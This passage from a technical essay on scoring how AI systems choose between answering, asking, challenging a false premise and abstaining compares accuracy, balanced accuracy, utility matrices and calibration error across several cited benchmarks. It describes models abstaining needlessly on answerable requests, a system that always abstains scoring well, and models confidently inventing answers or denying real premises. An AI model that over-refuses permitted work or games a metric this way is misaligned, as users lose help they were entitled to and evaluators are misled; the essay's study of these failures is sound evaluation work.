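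Kappa and macro F1 separate the two systems under this mix, but the gap comes from both the mix and the systems' behaviour. Balanced accuracy is the only measure in the table that stays the same for A and B, because recall doesn't depend on how many items each row has.

If the three other actions have equal shares and a share $a$ of items call for an answer, A's lead in accuracy is

$$0.34\,\frac{4a-1}{3}.$$

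This is zero at $a=\tfrac14$, the mix in the original test. A wins when the share of Answer items is higher than that, and B wins when it is lower. At 10% Answer items, for example, B leads by 65.6% to 58.8%. Anyone who assembles a test from parts can therefore determine the winner by choosing the share of Answer items, even if the replies stay the same.

In many well-known benchmarks, every item calls for an answer, which is the most extreme mix possible. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, notes that four tests common on leaderboards (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) give no credit for declining. A blind guess at a question with four options earns 0.25 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If such a test scored only the choice of action, A would get 96%, B 62% and a system that always answers 100%.

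Ravikumar argues that developers who choose models by these scores favor models that abstain less. The arithmetic is sound for any one test, but its effect on finished models is harder to establish because, as Ravikumar acknowledges, developers also train models for honesty in other ways.

A product's accuracy depends on its mix of requests as well as on the model. If the share of requests that call for an answer rose from 70% to 80%, and the other three shares went from 10% each to 10%, 5% and 5%, A's accuracy would rise from 83.6% to 87.5%. A team that tracked only accuracy might mistakenly credit the improvement to its latest update.

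### Merging the three ways of not answering

A test can also hide errors by merging columns. If Ask, Challenge and Abstain all count as "withheld an answer", wrong deferrals become correct. The merged accuracy is the old accuracy plus the share of wrong deferrals:

| | Four actions | Wrong deferrals | Answer or withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 65% | 5.25% | 70.3% |
| System B | 65% | 21.5% | 86.5% |

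B now seems far better than A. Its score rises by 21.5 points because 86 more replies count as correct, most of them abstentions where the user could have supplied a detail or needed a correction. If a user asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, "I can't know that" gets full credit. A program that gave this reply to every request would score 75%, which is higher than A's score, although its accuracy over the four actions would be 25%.

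AbstentionBench is the best-known published example of a merged class. Kirichenko and colleagues built it to test whether models withhold a definite answer when none is possible, and whether larger models or models trained to reason do so more reliably. It has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in six groups: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. Each question has a yes-or-no label for whether the model should abstain.

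The merged class suits that purpose because a question, a correction and an admission of ignorance all avoid the error they were looking for, an unsupported definite answer. A yes-or-no label also let them apply one judge to datasets from many teams, including moral dilemmas that don't fit neatly into any of the four rows used here.

The test revealed a one-sided error that accuracy would have hidden. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models with versions further trained in reasoning. In the next table, accuracy is the share of answerable questions the model got right, and both columns are averages over datasets.

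| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| The same model after reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| The same model after reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

In both pairs, accuracy rose by a few points while abstention recall fell by at least 20 points. These models are old, so the figures don't describe current ones, but they show why a developer who watches only accuracy can miss a large rise in overcommitment.

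The merged class doesn't show which replies disappeared. Qwen's 28-point drop could consist of lost clarifying questions, corrections or admissions of ignorance, and each would call for different training. The judge's instructions give "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" as an example of a question with a false premise. A reply that leopards don't have wings counts as abstention, and so does a bare refusal to help, although only the first tells the user what is wrong.

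Kirichenko and colleagues report results for each group of questions, which partly restores the rows. Later users of the benchmark do the same. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) sorts 100 prompts from each of 18 datasets into four groups, including one for false premises. This shows whether a model holds back less often on false premises than on unknown answers. But the columns remain merged, so a model that refuses every false-premise question without explanation still gets 100% recall in that group. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) adds a separate check for whether a reply notices that a condition is missing, but its abstention score still counts clarifying questions and remarks about false premises as one class.

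Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because precision was close to 1 on most datasets, so the models rarely abstained without need. But that precision holds only for the benchmark's mix of items that do and don't call for abstention. Suppose a model abstains on 66% of the items where it should, and has a precision of 95% on a test where half the items call for abstention. In a service where only 5% of requests call for it, the same behaviour would give a precision of 50%.

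### When merging changes a finding

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measured how merging changes a study's conclusions. It tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*, each with and without access to passages from a wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. Of the 1,000 questions, 700 had answers in those pages and 300 concerned items documented only later. One of the 300 asked how many armour points are given by copper horse armour, a real item that the wiki did not describe until July 2025.

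A model that doesn't know of copper horse armour should say that it lacks the information. Gemma 4 31B did so, but Qwen3 32B, in thinking mode, said that copper horse armour wasn't a recognised item and would give 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial. In the action matrix, it belongs in the Abstain row and the Challenge column, as a wrong deferral, and it would mislead a player who had the armour.

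When the models had no passages to consult, turning on thinking significantly lowered the rate of correct abstention for 8 of the 13 models that allowed the comparison, and raised it for none. Most of the lost abstentions became premise denials. When Thakur and colleagues repeated their analysis with a lenient rule that counted premise denials as abstentions, their conclusions about looking up passages held, but those about thinking and model release date changed.

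Their own scoring does merge one cell. If a model denies the premise of an answerable question, they count the reply as an attempt to answer. Needless challenges therefore don't lower the attempt rate, though they should lower the accuracy score.

Another of their results shows the same pattern as the reasoning comparison in AbstentionBench. Letting the models request up to two more rounds of passages barely changed answer accuracy (69.3% against 68.5%) but significantly lowered correct abstention in 30 of 40 configurations, where each configuration is a model with thinking on or off.

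### A prompt that produced challenges of every kind

Wagner ran an experiment in which accuracy is misleading even with only two actions. The questions came from CREPE, a collection of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators had marked which ones rest on a false premise. Wagner used 120 with false premises and 120 without, and fixed the hypotheses before running the test.

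With a standard prompt that asked for an answer, Llama-3.1-8B never explicitly contested a premise, true or false. When Wagner added an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering, the model contested 74% of the false premises, but also 57% of the sound questions. For instance, it claimed that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

Recall for Challenge had gone from 0% to 74%, which looks like a large success if you read only that row. Wagner's explanation is that the instruction made the model readier to object without helping it tell which premises were false. This explanation fits Qwen2.5-7B even better, since that model contested 76% of false premises and 78% of sound ones under the same prompt. Llama's gap was 17 points, which is more than chance would easily produce with 120 questions of each kind, so it could tell them apart to some extent.

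To make the challenges more selective, Wagner applied a probe to the model's internal state before it replied. The experiment used the half of the questions that the probe hadn't seen in training. If the probe's score suggested a false premise, the model got the challenge prompt, and otherwise it got the standard one. With a threshold that sent 35% of questions to the challenge prompt, Llama contested 42% of false premises and 14% of sound questions. When a random 35% got the challenge prompt instead, the rates were 26% and 20%, so the gain came from the probe's choices, not just from using the prompt less.

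Questions with false premises make up a far larger share of the balanced sample than of CREPE's test set, where they are 751 of 3,004 questions, or one quarter. The next table applies the reported rates to both mixes and counts every reply without an explicit challenge as an answer.

| Policy | False premises contested | Sound questions contested | Accuracy, half false | Accuracy, quarter false |
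|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never challenge | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Challenge prompt for all | 74% | 57% | 58.5% | 50.8% |
| Challenge prompt for a random 35% | 26% | 20% | 53.0% | 66.5% |
| Challenge prompt where the probe suggests it | 42% | 14% | 64.0% | 75.0% |

At the natural mix, the probe does not change accuracy. Out of 1,000 questions, a model that never challenges gives 250 unwarranted answers and no needless challenges. Using the probe results in 145 unwarranted answers and 105 needless challenges, which is also 250 errors.

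The tie occurs because the probe gains 42 correct replies per 100 false premises and loses 14 per 100 sound questions, which balance when sound questions are three times as common. The probe would raise accuracy if false premises made up a larger share of the questions and lower it if they made up a smaller one. With the probe, Qwen challenged 41% of false premises and 16% of sound questions, so its accuracy at the natural mix is about 73%, slightly lower than if it never challenged.

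Balanced accuracy separates the two policies, with 64% for the probe and 50% for never challenging. It is the better summary here, but it doesn't show whether 105 fewer unwarranted answers are worth 105 needless challenges. With 120 questions of each kind, the probe's 75% accuracy has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the exact tie in accuracy is partly luck.

Wagner says that the probe "roughly triples challenge precision". The reported rates don't support this. Precision is the share of challenges that were warranted, so on the balanced sample it is

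$$\frac{74}{74+57}\approx 56\% \quad\text{without the probe and}\quad \frac{42}{42+14}=75\% \quad\text{with it.}$$

At one quarter false premises, it rises from 30% to 50%:

$$\frac{0.25\times0.74}{0.25\times0.74+0.75\times0.57}\approx 30\%, \qquad \frac{0.25\times0.42}{0.25\times0.42+0.75\times0.14}=50\%.$$

That is an increase by a factor of 1.3 or 1.7. The factor grows as false premises become rarer, but it can't exceed the change in the ratio of the two contest rates, from 74:57 to 42:14, which is about 2.3, so no case mix gives a factor of three. The probe does make challenges more selective, but less than the claim suggests.

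Wagner's figures may also undercount challenges, including some under the standard prompt, because the program counted a reply as a challenge only if it contained one of a set of explicit denials. A challenge to a false premise can itself be wrong. Wagner's automatic comparison of Llama's explicit challenges with the annotators' corrections confirmed 53% of the challenges. Some of the rest were wrong, and others were probably correct but unusually worded. A Challenge cell therefore needs separate counts of right and wrong content, as does the top-left cell for answers.

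### What a single score is good for

Evaluators still sometimes need one number. A team that has trained dozens of versions of a model has to rank them, and a table of sixteen counts for each version doesn't provide a ranking. A single score is also easy to track from month to month, and choosing it in advance prevents a team from picking whichever figure improved. Opitz accepts that any summary of the table loses information but sees a need for one to rank and select classifiers.

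If the team knows the mix of requests its product receives, accuracy reweighted to that mix estimates the share of users who get the right action. If it doesn't, balanced accuracy is safer, because it doesn't depend on how many cases each row contains. Opitz suggests reporting both, with a formula, and naming several winners if there is no strong reason to rely on one measure. For four actions, kappa and the Matthews correlation add little, and the Matthews correlation can be higher for a model with the one-sided errors an evaluator wants to find.

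Ravikumar proposes that leaderboards report the abstention rate beside accuracy. This would distinguish A, which abstained on 18% of the items, from B, which abstained on 48%. But a system can abstain the right number of times on the wrong requests, and the rate does not measure questions or challenges.

Opitz recommends reporting recall for each class when there are few classes. This is more informative, but it still doesn't show which wrong action was chosen. With A's four recalls, the overcommitment rate could be anywhere from 0% to 45.3%, depending on how the errors are spread across the columns. The score should therefore appear with the overcommitment, over-deferral and wrong-deferral rates, the case mix, and the score of a system that always answers. A table of four actions is small enough to print in full, which lets readers recalculate any of these figures for their own mix of requests.

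To track performance over time, the team should keep the items and their weights fixed and plot the three error rates on the same chart as the score. If a product switched from A to B, its accuracy on the equal test would stay at 65%, but the share of answerable requests it left unanswered would rise from 4% to 38%.

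## How a utility score hides the same errors

Accuracy counts every error the same, whereas expected utility lets an evaluator set a separate value for each kind of outcome. Let $u_{ij}$ be the gain or loss when the gold action is $i$ and the model takes action $j$. These values form the utility matrix. With $w_i$ for the case mix and $r_{ij}$ for the row shares, as before, expected utility is

$$U = \sum_i \sum_j w_i\, r_{ij}\, u_{ij}.$$

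Accuracy is a special case of a utility score, with values of 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. With other values, the evaluator can penalize a harmful answer more than a needless question, which is an improvement. But the score is still a sum, so good results in one cell can cancel bad results in another.

### The price of a wrong answer

The simplest case has two actions, answering and abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs $c$ and abstaining earns 0. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average. This is more than zero when

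$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

At $c = 3$, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. At $c = 0$, as in ordinary accuracy, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile.

Ravikumar traces the rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which is about recognition systems that can reject a case instead of classifying it. The threshold and the ranking of models depend only on the relative sizes of the gaps between the three values, so doubling all three values or adding the same amount to each changes neither.

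Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argued that tests should state the penalty in the question itself. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded every reply as simply right or wrong. They proposed instructions that give the threshold, the penalty for a mistake and the zero for "I don't know", much as some exams announce negative marking. (They pair a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

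They state the penalty because no single value suits everyone, since the harm from a mistake depends on the problem, the application and the users. If the test doesn't reveal the penalty, a model that guesses often will do well under a low penalty and a cautious model will do well under a high one. Including the penalty in the question lets one model adapt and do best under every penalty.

The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), includes an experiment on what different scores reward. Kalai and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried to reduce errors by having the model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

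When the questions stated how errors and abstentions would be scored, the method improved every model's score at penalties of 1, 3 and 9. Scores also improved at a penalty of 0, but there the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which is a different method. These results don't establish whether models reliably follow a stated penalty.

### Leaderboards that subtract wrong answers

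Some leaderboards already penalise wrong answers. The best known is probably AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which asks 6,000 hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define its main score as

$$100 \times \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}.$$

A wrong answer therefore loses as much as a right one gains, so the threshold is 50%. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, had already listed the same measure, right answers minus wrong answers, under the name "effective reliability".

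In the original results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%. But GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of the questions and Grok 4 to about 39%, so their scores were roughly −10 and 0.

The leaderboard also reports accuracy and a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get fully right. Readers can mistake this for the share of all answers that are wrong. An article from deeplearning.ai, *independent ai testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defines it as wrong answers divided by total answers, yet gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Under that definition, the two figures couldn't total more than 100%. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions the model didn't get fully right, so it was wrong on about 40% of the test.

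The same arithmetic shows what makes up the current scores. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first and Claude Fable 5.1 third. The last three columns below are approximate values derived from the published figures.

| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

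Fable answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but it also makes more than four times as many errors. It would score higher than Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the reward for a right one. A penalty that low could suit a user who checks every answer, but not one who acts on the answers directly.

Other evaluations use different penalties. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that answer from a collection of documents, deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, which raises the confidence threshold for answering to 80%. It doesn't tell the systems about the penalty because it aims to measure how they behave as sold. Kalai and colleagues do state their penalties, to test whether a model can adapt to the stakes.

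The choice of penalty can reorder a leaderboard. Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight older models. When the penalty rose from 1 to 2, o1-preview fell from first to fifth, and Claude 3 Sonnet, which attempted only a quarter of the questions, rose from fourth to first. Ravikumar therefore recommends publishing scores for a range of penalties, so that developers can use the ranking that reflects how serious a failure would be for them.

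These scores cover only part of the action matrix. Jackson and colleagues designed every AA-Omniscience question to have one correct answer and to include all the context needed, so none calls for Ask or Challenge. If a model replies that it needs more context, the grader puts it in the same category as an admission of ignorance.

### Reporting abstention beside utility

A system that never answers scores zero on any of these tests. It would have come fourth among the 36 models in the original AA-Omniscience results, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, and first at both penalties in Ravikumar's rescored results. The score may be fair, since abstaining can be better than giving many wrong answers, but it doesn't show how many questions the system could answer correctly.

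Ravikumar's proposal to report the abstention rate beside accuracy also applies to utility. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why this helps. It tested GPT-5 mini on questions about little-known facts under several prompts. A simple prompt told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The I-CALM prompt also asked for a confidence rating, announced rewards and penalties, and listed principles of honest communication. The shares of right and wrong answers below are calculated from the published rates.

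| Prompt | Answered | Right | Wrong | Utility, penalty 1 | Utility, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 29.0% | 22.6% | 6.4% | 0.162 | 0.035 |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 36.4% | 20.0% | 0.164 | −0.237 |

With a penalty of 1, the two prompts score almost the same, although the I-CALM prompt produced about three times as many wrong answers. The answer rate shows the difference. Under the payoffs stated in the I-CALM prompt, which included 0.4 for abstaining, the simple prompt scores higher, 0.45 to 0.34.

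To check whether the model abstained on the right questions, Zong and colleagues also made it give its best guess whenever it abstained. With the simple prompt, the model had withheld 87.7% of the answers that would have been wrong, but also 53.2% of those that would have been right. With the I-CALM prompt, the figures were 63.6% and 19.2%. A low answer rate can reflect good judgement or excessive caution, and checking the guesses helps to distinguish the two.

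Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, show how these quantities fit together. They use a threshold $\tau$ and give $1-\tau$ for a right answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Utility is then

$$U_\tau = \text{share answered} \times (\text{accuracy on answered questions} - \tau).$$

A system can reach the same utility with a few reliable answers or with many less reliable ones. It scores higher than a system that always abstains only if its accuracy on the questions it answers is above the threshold.

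Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to show. On one set of trivia questions, it raised the share answered from 20.2% to 30.9%, compared with a filter based on the model's own confidence, and lowered the error rate among answers from 23.0% to 14.5%, so its higher utility didn't come simply from abstaining more. On a second set, the component again had higher utility than the filter, but lower utility than a system that always abstains.

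### Averaging over every penalty

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, avoid choosing one penalty by averaging over all of them. Their Behavioral Alignment Score applies to models that state a confidence $s$ with each answer. For a user with threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs $t/(1-t)$ and abstaining earns 0. The user accepts the answer if $s$ is at least $t$. Wu and colleagues give every threshold from 0 to 1 equal weight, so each answer contributes

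$$\int_0^s 1\,dt = s \quad\text{if right}, \qquad -\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s) \quad\text{if wrong}.$$

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.9 and a wrong one loses 1.4. At 99% confidence, a wrong answer loses 3.6. The loss grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%, so one near-certain mistake can dominate the average, as *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) points out.

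If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected contribution to the score is $s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$, where $s$ is the model's stated confidence. This is highest at $s = p$, so a model can't expect to gain by overstating or understating its confidence.

Wu and colleagues tested twelve models on factual, medical and mathematical questions. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had similar accuracy (19.4% and 20.2%) but scored −2.97 and −1.26. Llama gave more of its wrong answers with near-total confidence.

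After Wu and colleagues adjusted Llama's confidence using separate questions with known answers, its score rose considerably, to 0.024. The adjustment removed a serious fault, but a model with 19.4% accuracy that gave every answer a confidence of 19.4% would score almost the same, $0.194 + 0.806\ln(0.806) \approx 0.020$. The adjusted confidence was therefore hardly better than a constant at separating right answers from wrong ones.

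Averaging over penalties also involves a value judgement, because it weights users who accept answers at 10% confidence the same as those who require 90%. Wu and colleagues allow other weights for safety-critical uses. The score covers only answering and abstaining, so it can't show when a model should have asked or challenged.

### Values for four actions

With four actions, the utility matrix has sixteen values. A simple choice is +1 for the right action, −3 for overcommitment and −1 for any other error.

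| Gold action / predicted action | Answer | Ask | Challenge | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ask | −3 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Challenge | −3 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Abstain | −3 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Here, the −3 applies whenever the model answers but the gold action is something else, even if the answer is a lucky guess. A fuller matrix would also score right and wrong answers in the top-left cell differently.

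The invented systems A and B each take the right action on 260 of 400 items. A overcommits 115 times and makes 25 other errors, while B overcommits 16 times and makes 124 other errors. Their scores per item are

$$U_A = \frac{260 - 3\times115 - 25}{400} = -0.275, \qquad U_B = \frac{260 - 3\times16 - 124}{400} = 0.22.$$

Utility separates two systems that accuracy ranked as equal. The direction of the gap depends on the price of overcommitment, however. If it costs $k$ and other errors still cost 1, the scores are

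$$U_A = \frac{235 - 115k}{400}, \qquad U_B = \frac{136 - 16k}{400}.$$

A and B score the same at $k = 1$, where all errors carry the same penalty. B scores higher when $k$ is above 1, and A scores higher when it is below 1. At $k = 0.5$, A scores 0.44 and B scores 0.32. A value this low might suit a brainstorming tool, where users can ignore a bad suggestion but find needless questions annoying.

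The case mix can also reverse the ranking. In the earlier mix of 80% Answer, 10% Ask, 5% Challenge and 5% Abstain items, A scores 0.59 at the original penalty of 3, and B still scores about 0.22.

### A failure that other rows pay for

System C is also invented. On the same test, it produces this matrix:

| System C: gold / predicted | Answer | Ask | Challenge | Abstain | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
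| Answer | 98 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Ask | 8 | 88 | 0 | 4 | 100 |
| Challenge | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Abstain | 6 | 2 | 0 | 92 | 100 |
| Column total | 172 | 91 | 40 | 97 | 400 |

C takes the right action 318 times, overcommits 74 times and makes 8 other errors. Its utility is

$$U_C = \frac{318 - 3\times74 - 8}{400} = 0.22,$$

exactly the same as B's. Yet C answers 60% of the requests with a false premise, where B answers 6%. If a user asks why Disney cast Scarlett Johansson in the 1967 *Jungle Book*, C will more often than not invent a reason.

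Adding up the points in each row shows how the two systems reach the same total.

| Gold action | B's points | C's points | C's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 24 | 96 | +72 |
| Ask | −4 | 60 | +64 |
| Challenge | −8 | −140 | −132 |
| Abstain | 76 | 72 | −4 |
| Total | 88 | 88 | 0 |

C gains 136 points over B by answering more of the answerable requests and asking more of the necessary questions. It loses 132 points on false premises and 4 on requests that call for abstention, so the two totals are equal. C's good questions to other people don't help a user with a false belief, but in the total they offset the points C loses on false premises.

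B and C tie only because the penalty for overcommitment is exactly 3. With a penalty of 2, C would lead by 0.41 to 0.26, and with a penalty of 4, B would lead by 0.18 to 0.04. Real systems will rarely tie exactly, but one can still score higher than another despite a much worse failure in one row.

### Can one utility score be enough?

People who favour a single utility score can reply that, if the values are right, C's better service on other requests makes up for its failures on false premises. If that seems unacceptable, the −3 penalty for those failures was too small. Changing it to −4 for false-premise items alone gives B a score of 0.205 and C a score of 0.07. Anyone who chooses between B and C has to weigh their errors somehow, and a utility matrix at least makes the weights visible.

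The argument is sound when one organisation knows what requests it receives and can estimate how much harm each error does. A bank might estimate the harm from a wrong answer using past complaints, and the harm from a needless question using the number of customers who give up. But those estimates may not apply elsewhere. Kalai and colleagues call the true utility of a response "context specific and subjective". For example, an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented load limit for a lift.

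People may agree more easily on how to rank errors than on numerical penalties for them. OpenAI's published guidance, as Kalai and colleagues describe it, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but gives no numbers for the differences. For the invented systems, agreeing that overcommitment is worse than other errors would put B above A on the equal test. It wouldn't settle the choice between B and C, which depends on whether the penalty for overcommitment is above or below 3.

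An average loss can also fail to match any user's loss. If half the users lose 1 from an unwarranted answer because they check it, and the other half lose 5 because they act on it, the average loss is 3.

| Users | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|
| Those who lose 1 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Those who lose 5 | 0.14 | −0.15 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The choice between B and C matters to every user, although the averages suggest it doesn't. Giving C to the users who check and B to those who don't would raise the average to about 0.37, but a single score for all users would hide that option.

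The problem is worse when a row is rare. With the mix of 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%, C scores 0.79 and B 0.22, although C still answers 60% of false premises. B would overtake C only if the penalty for overcommitment were more than about 22 times the reward for a right action. In 1,000 requests with this mix, C answers 30 with a false premise and B answers 3, but B withholds an answer from 304 users who should have got one, compared with 16 for C. C is probably the better product if the 30 answers are about films, but if they are about drug doses, its 27 extra bad answers could matter more than B's 288 extra needless delays.

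The failures may also fall on one group of people. Ravikumar describes a model that abstains on medical questions in Swahili because it lacks the competence to answer them. Abstaining is the right action and utility rewards it, but Swahili speakers still get less help, and the overall score doesn't show this. Ravikumar recommends reporting abstention rates and accuracy on attempted questions for each group, using questions of equal difficulty.

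A utility score therefore works better for choosing a system for a known use than for ranking systems for everyone. In a general ranking, the evaluator can publish the penalty at which two systems change places, along with the case mix used to calculate it. Readers then only need to decide whether their own penalty is higher or lower. For B and C, that penalty is 3 on the equal test and about 22 when most requests are answerable. Some buyers won't accept a dangerous answer in return for any number of good ones. They need a limit on that cell of the matrix, because under any finite penalty, enough gains elsewhere could still offset the failure.

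## Why a calibrated confidence score does not settle the choice of action

A model with a fixed confidence threshold answers when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains. Accurate confidence does not ensure that such a model acts well, though developers might expect it to. A model can pass the standard test of confidence even when its confidence is far off for a whole row of the action matrix. And when a model withholds an answer, even a perfect estimate of whether that answer is right does not determine whether the model should ask, challenge or abstain.

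### How errors in confidence cancel

The standard test is expected calibration error, or ECE. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used it to show that the neural networks of the time were poorly calibrated. To measure how far a model departs from perfect calibration, the evaluator sorts its $n$ replies into $M$ bins by confidence, for instance one bin for every 10 percentage points. For each bin $B_m$, the evaluator compares the share of right replies, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, with the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, and then averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bins:

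$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose 80 of 100 replies at 90% confidence are right, and 65 of 100 replies at 60% confidence are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 5 points, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which is their average here, is 7.5 points, or 0.075.

In another invented case, a model gives 200 replies, all at 80% confidence, and 160 are right, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Half of the questions are sound and half have a false premise. A reply to a false-premise question counts as right if it corrects the premise.

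| Questions | Confidence | Right replies | Error in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 98 of 100 | 18 points too low |
| False premise | 80% | 62 of 100 | 18 points too high |
| All | 80% | 160 of 200 | none |

The formula averages the gaps within each bin before taking the absolute value, so the two errors cancel. Narrower bins wouldn't help, because every reply has the same confidence.

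The cancellation matters when someone uses the score to decide whether to reply. If a right reply earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, replying is worthwhile only when confidence is above 75%, and all 200 replies pass that threshold. The replies to sound questions earn 92 points in total, but the replies to false-premise questions lose 52, so it would have been better to withhold the replies to false-premise questions.

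The perfect score also depends on the mix of cases. If nine in ten questions were sound, 94.4% of the replies would be right with the same behaviour, and the ECE would be 14.4 points.

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) noted that overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can cancel out, bringing the calibration error close to zero. A drop in the error can therefore mean that the model has improved or only that its mistakes cancel out more. *V-ECE* (2026) divides calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, which shows the direction of any overall bias. But both parts are zero in the example, because the method also pools replies with the same score.

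The remedy is to calculate the error separately for each group of questions. *Multicalibration* requires confidence to be calibrated within every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example that if medical questions are on the list, a user can trust the scores on average across medical questions, not only across all topics. For an action matrix, the obvious groups are the four rows.

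Splitting by row works in a test, where the gold actions are known, but some groups may not appear on anyone's list. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, developed a method that looks for them. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and $f(X)$ the confidence. They estimate the average difference for inputs like $x$:

$$\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y - f(X) \mid X = x\,].$$

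A negative value means overconfidence and a positive one underconfidence. The method learns to place inputs with similar errors close together, then averages over neighbours, because a single right or wrong prediction gives little information about a probability.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar first simulated 10,000 cases in three clusters, with confidence too high in one, too low in another and accurate in the third. The overall results suggested good calibration, but the method's error estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. They then examined twelve language models on four benchmarks. Many model-benchmark pairs showed both overconfidence and underconfidence, while others erred mostly in one direction. Opposite errors therefore cancel often enough to be worth checking for, but a low ECE doesn't always hide them.

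### Four probabilities and one decision

Suppose a model has perfectly accurate probabilities for which action a request calls for. If the right action is worth +1, overcommitment −3 and any other error −1, the best action is the one with the highest expected value. The two invented cases below differ only in that the probabilities for Ask and Challenge are swapped.

| Action | Probability, first case | Expected value | Probability, second case | Expected value |
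|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.55 | −0.80 | 0.55 | −0.80 |
| Ask | 0.35 | **−0.30** | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| Challenge | 0.05 | −0.90 | 0.35 | **−0.30** |
| Abstain | 0.05 | −0.90 | 0.05 | −0.90 |

In the first case, answering is worth $0.55 - 3\times0.45 = -0.80$ and asking is worth $0.35 - 0.65 = -0.30$, so the model should ask. In the second case it should challenge. The highest probability is 0.55 for Answer in both cases, so a model that kept only that number couldn't tell whether to ask or challenge. The most probable action isn't the best one in either case, because the penalty for a needless question is much smaller than the penalty for an unwarranted answer. Answering would be the best action only if the penalty for overcommitment were less than about 1.9.

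One might think that a single number could at least settle whether to answer. If $p$ is the probability that the request calls for an answer and $q$ is the largest of the other three probabilities, answering is worth $4p-3$ and the best alternative is worth $2q-1$. Answering is therefore best when

$$p > \frac{1+q}{2}.$$

For the model to answer, the probability $p$ that answering is right has to exceed 2/3 if all the remaining probability is on one alternative, but only 4/7, or about 57%, if it is spread evenly over three. At 60%, the model should ask if the other 40% is all on Ask, but answer if the 40% is spread about evenly, because then no single alternative is likely to be right. Above 2/3, the model should answer however the rest is distributed, so one number is enough for easy requests.

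Tests of calibration have the same gap. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes calibration of a model's full list of probabilities from calibration of its highest probability alone, and uses the latter because it is more practical. A model could pass that weaker test on both cases in the table and still have the probabilities for Ask and Challenge swapped.

The confidence that language models usually report is the probability that a particular answer is right, not the probability that the request calls for an answer. A model might have 50% confidence in "Scarlett Johansson" because the question doesn't make clear which film the user means. It might have the same confidence in a minor actor's year of birth because its sources give two conflicting dates. Asking the user would resolve the first uncertainty but probably not the second.

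### What confidence in an answer measures

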